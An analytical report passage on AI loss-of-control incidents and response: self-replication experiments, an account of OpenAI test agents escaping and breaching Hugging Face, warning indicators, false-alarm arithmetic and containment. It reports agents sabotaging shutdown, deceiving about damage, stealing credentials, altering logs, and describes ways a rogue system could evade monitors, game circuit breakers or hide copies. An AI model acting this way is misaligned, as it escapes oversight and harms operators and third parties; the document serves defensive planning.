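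The best clue to how quickly responders would have to act comes from an experiment by Palisade Research. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small model one instruction on a computer in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and installed a working copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per step, without human intervention.

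The researchers had supplied the target machines, each with suitable chips and a deliberate weakness. A real escape by a much larger model would probably take longer, but a company could easily spend three hours working out whom to call.

Gruetzemacher expects that an incident that spreads beyond one data centre will rarely stop at two or three, because by then the system is likely to be running in many places. Responders would then have to disrupt networks instead of isolating one building.

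### A population of self-copying agents

In 2024 the evaluation organisation METR described rogue replication, then hypothetical, as a distinct threat in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. The following year Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute broke this ability down into 86 tasks, covering how an agent would obtain resources, extract model weights, install them on new machines and stay there. They found that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat yet, but could do many of the tasks and were improving rapidly. They did not test the tasks as one continuous sequence.

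Air and colleagues counted how often an AI agent broke into a prepared computer and left a working model on it, excluding runs in which the agent refused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. Both copied a freely downloadable model because they had no access to their own weights. The best of the downloadable models copied itself in 33% of runs.

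The agents in these experiments were following instructions, and the targets had no layers of defence, so the results are evidence that agents can replicate under easy conditions but little evidence about whether they would do so unprompted. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they had on it gave conflicting results. They rated loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. The weakness of the evidence is therefore not very reassuring.

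Company policies have moved the other way. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer lists autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger its "ASL-3" safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that cannot delay a release. Meanwhile, Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that METR expected the robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months".

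How long people would have to respond depends on how fast the number of rogue copies grows. The rogue-replication timeline of *AI 2027*, a scenario rather than a forecast from data, has about 100,000 rogue instances in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. At that pace, a month's delay would roughly double the number of copies to find.

A population of self-replicating agents can shrink even if responders are far from perfect. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a branching-process model, also common in epidemiology, to show when one compromised agent can start an outbreak. In such models, the population can keep growing only if each copy produces, on average, more than one further copy before someone removes it. If a copy replicates every ten days on average and survives for twenty, it leaves about two successors, and the population grows. If responders find each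 copy after eight days, it leaves an average of 0.8, and the population eventually dies out. Patching weaknesses slows replication, and monitoring shortens each copy's life. However, real agents could change their methods, and a single undetected dormant copy could start the process again.

### Fast cascades

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that, according to later research, high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to this "flash crash" by exploiting temporary imbalances but did not cause it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* classes it as a cascade in which each participant behaved correctly given its inputs, but together they amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone. A single firm's software can also do great damage this quickly. In August 2012 software at the trading company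 Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and the company lost over $460 million.

Neither event was a loss of control in the strict sense, since both ended quickly and the financial system could bear the cost. But they show that a failure can leave too little time for people to respond, since nobody can investigate, call a meeting and authorise a shutdown in 15 minutes.

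AI agents could bring the same problem to other parts of the economy. A cascade through electricity or food distribution would be much harder to reverse than a fall in share prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reported no known case of chaotic dynamics among the frontier systems at the time. Gruetzemacher cites a case of emergent coordination from January 2026, when agents running on the OpenClaw software interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

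A cascade needs rapid connections and systems with standing permission to act, so measures against it have to target those. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which would give people and other agents more time to respond. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tiered automatic halts, from limits on a few very active agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. Both measures would have to be in place before a cascade began. They would also have to cover every organisation involved, because when agents belong to several organisations, none of those organisations can reach the whole system alone.

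### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control permanently without any AI system seeking power. According to the paper, economies and states serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their people. Automated security forces would also remove the check that human soldiers provide when they refuse an order.

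Even if people noticed that they were losing control and objected, each remedy would put strain somewhere else. If the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, citizens depend on the state for their income just when the state no longer depends on them for taxes. Any company or country that holds back on AI also risks losing to those that do not.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that this account is too mechanical. Its feedback loops only ever make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas new technologies have usually provoked conflict, organised resistance and changes of course. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because resistance works through strikes, votes and refusals, and Kulveit and colleagues expect these kinds of leverage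 to fade. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the backlash comes before that leverage fades.

Estimates of the time available are little more than guesses. Andrew Critch, a researcher quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, and thinks most of that probability falls between 2030 and 2040. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models the time to irreversibility in years, assuming that institutions lose 8% of their capacity annually. At that rate, half would be gone in a little over eight years, but the 8% is an extrapolation from studies of outsourcing and skill loss. There is even less direct evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that severe signs of dependence and attachment in real chatbot conversations were rare but rising up to November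 2025, though this finding concerns individuals rather than whole societies.

Emergency response is poorly suited to a gradual loss of control, because there is no machine to isolate and no obvious day on which to start. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A slow decline could also end quickly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which small disruptions wear down a society's resilience until one critical event sets off a catastrophe.

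### Whether "impossible" describes the AI or the society

Gruetzemacher claims that preparation can make it possible, though extremely costly, to regain control in cases where it would otherwise be impossible. He suggests, for example, that autonomous robots should stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure that humans control. This requirement should be built into the hardware so that software cannot override it.

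Whether people can recover from a loss of control depends on the society as well as the AI system. Suppose a rogue system commands a million robots that guard the power stations and chip factories it runs on. If the robots can operate indefinitely, people may have no way to dislodge the system. If the robots shut down after a day without human authorisation, people can withhold that authorisation and retake the sites. The AI is equally capable in both cases, and only the robots that society has built differ.

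In the same society, a more capable AI could make recovery impossible again by talking the keyholders into renewing the authorisation or by building robots without the lock. Gruetzemacher assumes that systems which are secure today would also withstand a superintelligence, and he treats the manipulation of people as a separate and much less certain line of attack. He also wants an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, which experts would have to draw up and keep revising. One missing condition could make the others useless, and those who think no plan could work against a superintelligence would expect it to find the gap.

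So the boundary depends on both sides, and preparation can probably move some cases across it. The argument is strongest where a system needs equipment that people can physically withhold, and weakest where it can get what it needs by persuading someone. The argument has not been tested in practice, and it doesn't apply once extinction has happened, since nobody would be left to recover.

Some losses of control may be impossible to end only because nobody would accept the harm involved in ending them. If cutting the power would stop a rogue system but also kill millions of people, leaders may refuse to do it. Food reserves and backup power for hospitals would reduce that harm, though they would not weaken the AI.

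Gradual disempowerment becomes a loss of control when people no longer have a realistic way to reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI is not enough to cause this, as long as people keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI systems, and institutions able to change the arrangement. By the same reasoning, a country makes recovery harder if it loses its last manual payment system and the people who can run it, even if its AI systems never improve.

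## Detecting a loss of control and declaring an emergency

Responders can run out of time before they know that anything is wrong. To respond in time, someone has to detect odd behaviour, verify its cause and declare an emergency. If monitoring software shows an account copying very large files at three in the morning, investigators might trace this to a scheduled backup, a thief or a model copying out its own weights. Declaring an emergency means deciding that the event justifies measures that will disrupt other people's work, such as disconnecting a data centre. A company that knows what is happening can still fail to act because it thinks the disruption would be too great.

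### Seven indicators

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven kinds of behaviour that could signal progress towards a loss of control.

| Indicator | What the system does | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues its own aims covertly while appearing aligned | Gaps in its written reasoning, or invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users, operators or weak oversight | Different behaviour towards people who are easily influenced |
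| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs | Answers that differ between tests and real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | A return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, data or human help beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections or requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that only looked right in training | Good results in training and harmful ones in new situations |
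| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less aligned in use | Changes to the model that nobody logged, or declining truthfulness |

The institute borrows its method, called indications and warning, from US intelligence analysts, who developed it during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. An *indicator* is something that analysts decide in advance to look for, such as a build-up of military equipment, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening. Analysts use the indicators to decide what information to collect, and one indication, or several together, can trigger a planned response.

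For AI, the institute counts evidence from both experiments and real use. For example, in 79 of 100 runs of a test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, an indication of self-preservation. A developer using the method might watch for the same behaviour in products already on sale, and prepare a stronger response in case a model also acquired resources without authorisation.

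Writing the list in advance makes it harder to explain away worrying observations one at a time. But some indicators are much stronger evidence of a loss of control than others. An agent acquiring permissions nobody gave it is a clear violation, and ordinary security logs may show it. Goal misgeneralisation is a much broader indicator. The institute's examples include coding assistants that write working but insecure software, and it cites research that found security flaws in about 12% of the code in more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Such flaws matter, but they are weak evidence that anyone is about to lose control of the assistant. The institute also acknowledges that a loss of control could happen in ways nobody has foreseen, and so might match none of the seven indicators.

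### The missing threshold

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found that there was no clear threshold for an emergency response. AI companies' published safety frameworks also disagreed on how to escalate a risk, and there was no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. Two companies could therefore see the same event and reach opposite decisions. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures.

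The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels, published in February 2026, partly fill this gap. At level 0 nobody has observed any indications, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across different deployments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5 control mechanisms have broken down and harm is occurring on a large scale. Ritika Verma, who helped devise the levels, explains in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from 3 to 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

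The coding agent that wiped a production database shows how hard the scale would be to apply. The incident was isolated, which suggests level 2. But the agent also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The institute classes this behaviour as deception, self-preservation and scheming. Three indicators in one case, concealment and real harm are all features of level 4. Yet people stopped the agent easily, so by Verma's test the incident should be at level 3 or below.

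The difficulty arises because the scale combines how common such behaviour is worldwide with how serious a single case is. An emergency threshold should depend mainly on seriousness, because the first system to escape and entrench itself would be an isolated incident. Responders who waited for a pattern would lose the time when the system was easiest to contain.

OpenAI has since adopted a more definite rule for its own research. If a serious alert reaches its safety, security and research staff and they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The rule works for pausing an experiment inside one company, but it would be reckless to declare a national emergency on the same basis.

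### Eight weeks from first sighting to explanation

OpenAI introduced this rule after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Some agents looked for the answers outside the test, inferred that Hugging Face might have them, and broke in. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

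| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission and left one another messages on a shared internal service | An OpenAI team observed both |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service, which failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
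| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | After a new alert, OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI and Hugging Face established the connection |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the remaining copies of the models |

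Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) dates the detection to "earlier this week", so it came at most five days after the break-in began. The company removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that a weekend attack had exposed a weakness.

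Verifying the cause took longer. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were behind the attack, but it assumed that an attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. The log contained more than 17,000 events, and the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused much of the analysis because the log was full of attack commands. These were Anthropic's models, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face then ran a downloadable Chinese model on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

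OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected its data. The discovery that OpenAI's own agents were responsible came partly by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, both companies had also found the same outside account in their investigations. About eight weeks had passed since an OpenAI team first saw agents reach the internet without permission.

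The clearest failure to declare an emergency was the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. The monitoring tool had detected the scanning, and staff had correctly traced it to agents that were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. OpenAI did not begin to shut the test down for good until 22 days later. Knowing that the activity came from a hacking test may have reassured staff, but agents can behave dangerously even when their origin is known. In early July, the people in charge of incident response also failed to grasp the significance of the message board, which other staff had seen in May. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

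Delay mattered even after staff took an alert seriously. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained control of the machine that hosted their test environment. OpenAI found and shut down one last copy from the same family of models on 29 July.

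None of this was a catastrophe, and most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models were running under reduced safeguards. In OpenAI's later experiments, using the instructions and software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from the company itself, but it is a good reason not to assume that deployed products would behave the same way. However, OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to evade human reviewers, and a system that did try might have gone unnoticed for longer.

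Other companies have had similar incidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### Why most alarms would be false

Companies should not treat every alert as an emergency. Real losses of control are presumably very rare among the unusual events that monitoring turns up, so most alarms will be false even if the detector is good.

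Suppose one in 10,000 events worth investigating is a real loss of control, and a detector catches 95% of the real cases but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million events, 100 are real, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which gives 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or about 1%, are correct.

Now suppose a second, equally accurate check examines everything the first one flagged. If the two checks' errors are independent, the second flags about 90 of the 95 real cases and only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. An event that both checks flag is then real about 47% of the time.

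| When to raise the alarm | Real cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million events | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the event | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| At least one of two checks flags it | Almost 100 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Both checks flag it | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three checks all flag it | 86 | 1 | 99% |

Requiring more checks to agree makes an alarm more believable but misses more real cases. If three checks had to agree, the alarm would miss about 14 of every 100 real cases, compared with five for a single check.

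All these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common real cases are. If one event in 100 were real, a single flag would be right 49% of the time. Knowing about earlier warnings should therefore change how staff judge a new one. By 27 June an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Anyone who knew this should have considered the new alert much more likely to be serious than one with no such history.

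### What to do automatically

A response is worthwhile on average if the harm it prevents in real cases outweighs the harm it does in false alarms. After one check in the example, there are about 105 false alarms for every real case, so the response must prevent at least 105 times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false alarm. After two checks, it needs to prevent only about 1.1 times as much.

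Pausing an experiment for an hour could easily meet the stricter requirement, because it does little harm and staff can resume the work afterwards, but disconnecting a hospital's network might not, since needless disconnections could kill patients. It therefore makes sense to let a single flag trigger mild, reversible measures automatically, and to require a second check before drastic ones. OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows roughly this logic, and the company is also working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. But after thousands of needless pauses, even brief ones, staff would be strongly tempted to raise the threshold or ignore the alerts.

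A fast cascade would leave no time for a second check, so people must be able to tolerate the automatic measures against it when a false alarm triggers them.

### When two checks fail together

The 47% figure holds only if the two checks' errors are independent. Suppose half of the first check's false alarms come from authorised hacking exercises, and the second check also flags all of these, along with 1% of the other false alarms. About 5,050 false alarms would remain. An event flagged twice would be real less than 2% of the time, so the second check would have added very little.

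A deceptive system can make both checks miss the same real case, for instance if both depend on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its present system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because these agents wrote very openly about their attempts to cheat. However, the Institute for Security and Technology cites research showing that models do not always disclose their reasoning, and that they behave covertly less often when they recognise a test. A detector that catches 95% of cases in tests might therefore catch far fewer when a system is hiding, and a second detector reading the same text would not help much.

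A system could also tamper with the evidence. In a summary of an outside investigation into the July attack, Greenblatt (2026) describes agents working together for days to trick the software that scored their test, including by trying to alter logs. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the records that ultimately reached its graders and monitors. But an agent that used stolen credentials to disable a monitoring tool could defeat every check that relied on it. Agents could also cause false alarms. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity in its log, and enough decoys could hide a correct alert.

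To be independent, checks should therefore draw on different records, at least one of which the AI system cannot change, and different people should interpret those records. Using two different programs is not enough. The comparison of credentials on 20 July worked partly because Hugging Face had investigated the attack without relying on OpenAI's account of it.

Outside investigators can provide a further check, but so far they have worked too slowly to help during an incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behaviour for METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. They published their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack. Outsiders would need access to the relevant records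 before an alert arrived to help decide whether it was real.

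## Containing a system that is no longer under control

Once responders believe an alarm, they have to stop the system from spreading and acting. The difficulty depends partly on *confinement*, the limits people placed on the system before anything went wrong. *Containment* begins when those limits have failed and the system is running where it should not be.

### The boxed AI and the halting problem

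A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. One long-standing proposal for controlling it is to keep it in a box, meaning a sealed computer with little or no connection to the outside world. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objected that a box that let no information out would be "impossible, or at least pointless". People want a powerful system for its answers, and the answers they receive can also influence them.

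Testers face a milder version of this trade-off. When the UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models on simulated computer networks, it isolated the agents from its other systems but gave them internet access. Full isolation would have been safer, but the institute wanted the test to reflect what a capable human attacker could do.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, go further and argue that nobody could guarantee the safety of a boxed superintelligence even in principle. By "containment" they mean what this section calls confinement. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

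No checker, Harm(R, D), can always correctly report whether running program R on data D will harm humans, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any harmless program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no general containment procedure can exist either, because it would have to include such a checker.

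The proof is valid, but it covers much less than the paper's title suggests. *On Controllability of AI* notes that the result holds only for arbitrary programs. No single procedure can judge every program correctly, but some programs are easy to judge, such as one that adds two numbers and stops. A checker that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if it rejects every program it cannot show to be safe. Such a checker is possible, though it has the drawback of rejecting many harmless programs.

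Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would include every program a universal computer can run, on input that may be as complex as the state of the world. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, so no general procedure can predict everything it might do, but people can still unplug its network cable. Isolation limits what a program can affect, whatever the program does, and the theorem does not show that such limits must fail. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, also argues that the argument does not rule out practical safety work.

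The practical problem is that real boxes have flaws, as the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment showed.

### Limits set in advance

Stix and colleagues propose limiting three things before deploying a system. The *deployment context* is the system's job and setting, such as scheduling operations in a hospital. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities available to it, such as an email account. *Permissions* are what it may do with them, such as reading messages but not sending any. They focus on these three because researchers don't yet know enough about which of a model's abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control.

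An organisation following this advice would first decide whether the setting is high-stakes, such as military systems or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. For each affordance, it would ask whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it. It would then grant only the permissions the task needs. Stix and colleagues add that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

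The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, gives similar but more detailed advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates this interim guidance to 20 August 2026 and notes that formal guidance will replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants agents always to run in a sandbox, an environment that limits the local and network resources they can reach. The NCSC recommends blocking all network connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones. For especially risky work, the best option is a disconnected environment with the tools and information downloaded beforehand.

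The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside access, with the model running locally. It describes a similar scale for computing hardware, from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated equipment. The NCSC also suggests initially running experiments during office hours, when more people are watching.

Such limits make an escape less likely and leave responders fewer connections to cut if one happens. But they work only while the system stays within them, and they are expensive and inconvenient. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems broader access in more sensitive settings. They argue that society will probably eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some systems have or could obtain enough access to cause a loss of control if they malfunctioned.

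### Five things to cut off

Gruetzemacher proposes containing an escaped system by attacking the infrastructure it needs, which he divides into data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. The list is roughly in order of how much collateral damage each shutdown would cause, from least to most. A system needs all five to function worldwide, but it may survive locally with fewer. At this stage, responders only need to stop the system from operating freely, not destroy it.

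The resources worth attacking probably depend on how long the system has been loose. A model that escaped recently needs chips, electricity and usually a network, and people who do not know it is there keep all of these running. It needs robots and factories only once it has to manage without human workers, so closing chip factories would do nothing to stop it in its first month.

The least disruptive step is usually to revoke the system's credentials (the passwords, digital keys and logged-in sessions that give it access to other services). The NCSC advises giving every agent its own identity, so that an operator can cancel one agent's access without locking out staff. It also advises making credentials expire as soon as is practical. A stolen key that lasts an hour stops working within the hour, even if nobody notices the theft. Better still, a separate program can add the key to each request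 so that the agent never sees it.

Revoking a system's credentials fails when responders do not know which ones it holds. OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets in July, and even one that staff overlooked could have let them back in. Revocation also fails if the system can issue itself new credentials or get in without a password through a software flaw.

Segmenting a network means dividing it into zones and blocking traffic between them. This can keep a system in one office from reaching the rest of a company, but it does little if copies are already running in several zones. The system can also cross between zones through any service they still share, as OpenAI's agents did through the shared internal service. If the system has taken over the machines that block the traffic, it can remove the blocks.

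An agent often runs on one machine and sends requests to a model on another. The NCSC therefore advises operators to make sure they can cut agents off from both the model and the network, because ending an agent's process may not be enough. If the only copy of the weights is on the developer's servers, cutting the link to the model should stop every agent that depends on that model. This won't work if the weights have already been copied elsewhere, or if the agent can switch to a freely downloadable model.

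Cloud companies can deny a system computing power by suspending its accounts or shutting down the clusters it uses. This works only if the companies can tell which customer is the rogue system, and it works best against a large model, which few sites can run. A model small enough to run on office computers could operate in many more places and would be harder to find. Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated system may have spread to consumer devices or other equipment that authorities cannot easily target.

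Containing a system does not undo the actions it has already started. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not stop the payment, and responders who see no activity on their dashboard could conclude that the problem is over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions. Responders therefore need a record of what the system has sent and where.

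The NCSC's advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for their own agents. The one part that helps outsiders encourages operators to make their agents' activity easy to trace, such as by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. Such a label could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it did not know whose agents had broken in, although an agent trying to hide might remove it. Government plans are at an earlier stage. Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026) quotes the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the government will "now develop" ways to respond to such incidents, including ways to contain them.

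### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher would apply these measures through circuit breakers after an accident, and through escalation against a system that deliberately resists control. A circuit breaker is a measure set up in advance that triggers automatically and can be reset quickly. For example, US stock markets halt trading when prices fall too fast, and an emergency shutdown system stops a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range. Both interruptions give people time to investigate before they restart.

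An escalation ladder starts with a limited measure, such as isolating one machine, and moves to harsher ones if that fails. Each step requires approval from a higher authority and stays in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher takes the idea from nuclear strategy, where a ladder also lets a state signal its resolve and leaves the other side a way to back down. For AI, the ladder's main purpose is to keep the response proportionate and settle who must authorise it.

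He then sorts incidents into three classes according to how much disruption they justify.

| Class | Extent of the response | Escalation against an adversary | Circuit breakers for an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, at most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, mandatory human approval |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
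| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

OpenAI's July incident would presumably be Class 0, since nobody had to restrict wider infrastructure to end it. Class 2 measures could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures because a false alarm would be a catastrophe. He makes a possible exception, with extreme thresholds, for cases where people could no longer carry out the measures themselves.

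He suggests escalating to a class of measures once the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would do. This rule seems too slow for a growing threat. Suppose dividing a national network would cost $50 billion, and a rogue system has so far done $5 billion of damage, a figure that doubles every month. Responders would wait more than three months, while the system spread and became harder to contain. If there were a 10% chance that it would eventually cause $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss would already be $100 billion, twice the cost of acting.

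A rule based on expected damage also has weaknesses, because nobody can estimate that 10% well, and a small chance of extinction could seem to justify almost any measure. Still, responders have to consider future harm somehow, and Gruetzemacher himself does so for Class 2, which he would reserve for imminent human disempowerment.

### When the system adapts

Unlike a reactor, an AI system might learn where its shutdown threshold is. It could keep its activity just below the level that trips a circuit breaker, tamper with the sensors, or set off so many false alarms that operators turn the mechanism off. Stock markets are a somewhat closer comparison because traders know the rules and may rush to sell before a halt, but traders rarely want to destroy the exchange.

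Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that the connection stays cut if the mechanism is compromised. This prevents a system from keeping itself online by sabotaging the breaker. However, a system could then cause disruption by sabotaging breakers to disconnect a hospital or a bank. Essential services would need a way to keep working while disconnected.

A quick reset is useful after an accident but dangerous when the system can wait out the pause. Market prices can't plan another crash during a trading halt, but a rogue AI system could use the pause to prepare, and come back knowing which of its activities had triggered the alarm.

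Escalation suits an adversary better, but it has a similar problem. The system can learn from each mild measure that people have noticed it and how they respond. If responders revoke one set of credentials on Monday and suspend one cloud account on Tuesday, a capable system may spend the time between making copies elsewhere. It would often be better to quietly find as many of its machines and accounts as possible and then cut them all off at once, though the search also gives it time to spread. The case for skipping the milder measures is probably strongest when a capable system has only just escaped and has no backup.

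### Knowing when it is gone

Responders can safely lift containment only after threat neutralisation, which means removing the system itself. After an accident, this may only require disabling the mechanism through which the systems were interacting. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a diagnostic "safe mode" until responders have checked them.

An adversarial system could prepare to survive containment. In Gruetzemacher's example, it splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many consumer devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When news reports suggest that containment is ending, the program reassembles the model, which can then use lessons from its failed first attempt. He concedes that running a model across such devices might be too slow and resource-intensive to be practical. But the pieces would only need to survive until the system could reach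 better hardware. A contained system that is still running could also try to deceive or persuade the people removing it.

A lack of activity is weak evidence that a system has been removed, because a dormant copy and a deleted one look the same from outside. Even a good search can leave a lot of doubt. If there are ten hidden copies and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one, it will miss at least one about 65% of the time. With a 99% chance per copy, the figure falls to about 10%. Both figures assume that the search finds or misses each copy independently. If every copy uses the same hiding method, a search that misses one may well miss them all.

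Investigators could get stronger evidence by accounting for the copies. Moving a large model's weights should leave traces in network records because the files are so big, and investigators could try to match every large transfer to a copy they had found. They would need logs that the system could not alter, which the NCSC recommends keeping where possible. This method would work less well if the system had moved the weights in small pieces over several months.

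Responders can also reduce the risk from hidden copies. Hugging Face, for example, rebuilt its affected machines, so it did not have to prove that each old one was clean. After rebuilding, responders could reconnect one part of a network at a time, watch it for the behaviour they saw before, and disconnect it if that behaviour returned. Fixing the flaw that let the system in would make it harder for the system to get back in.

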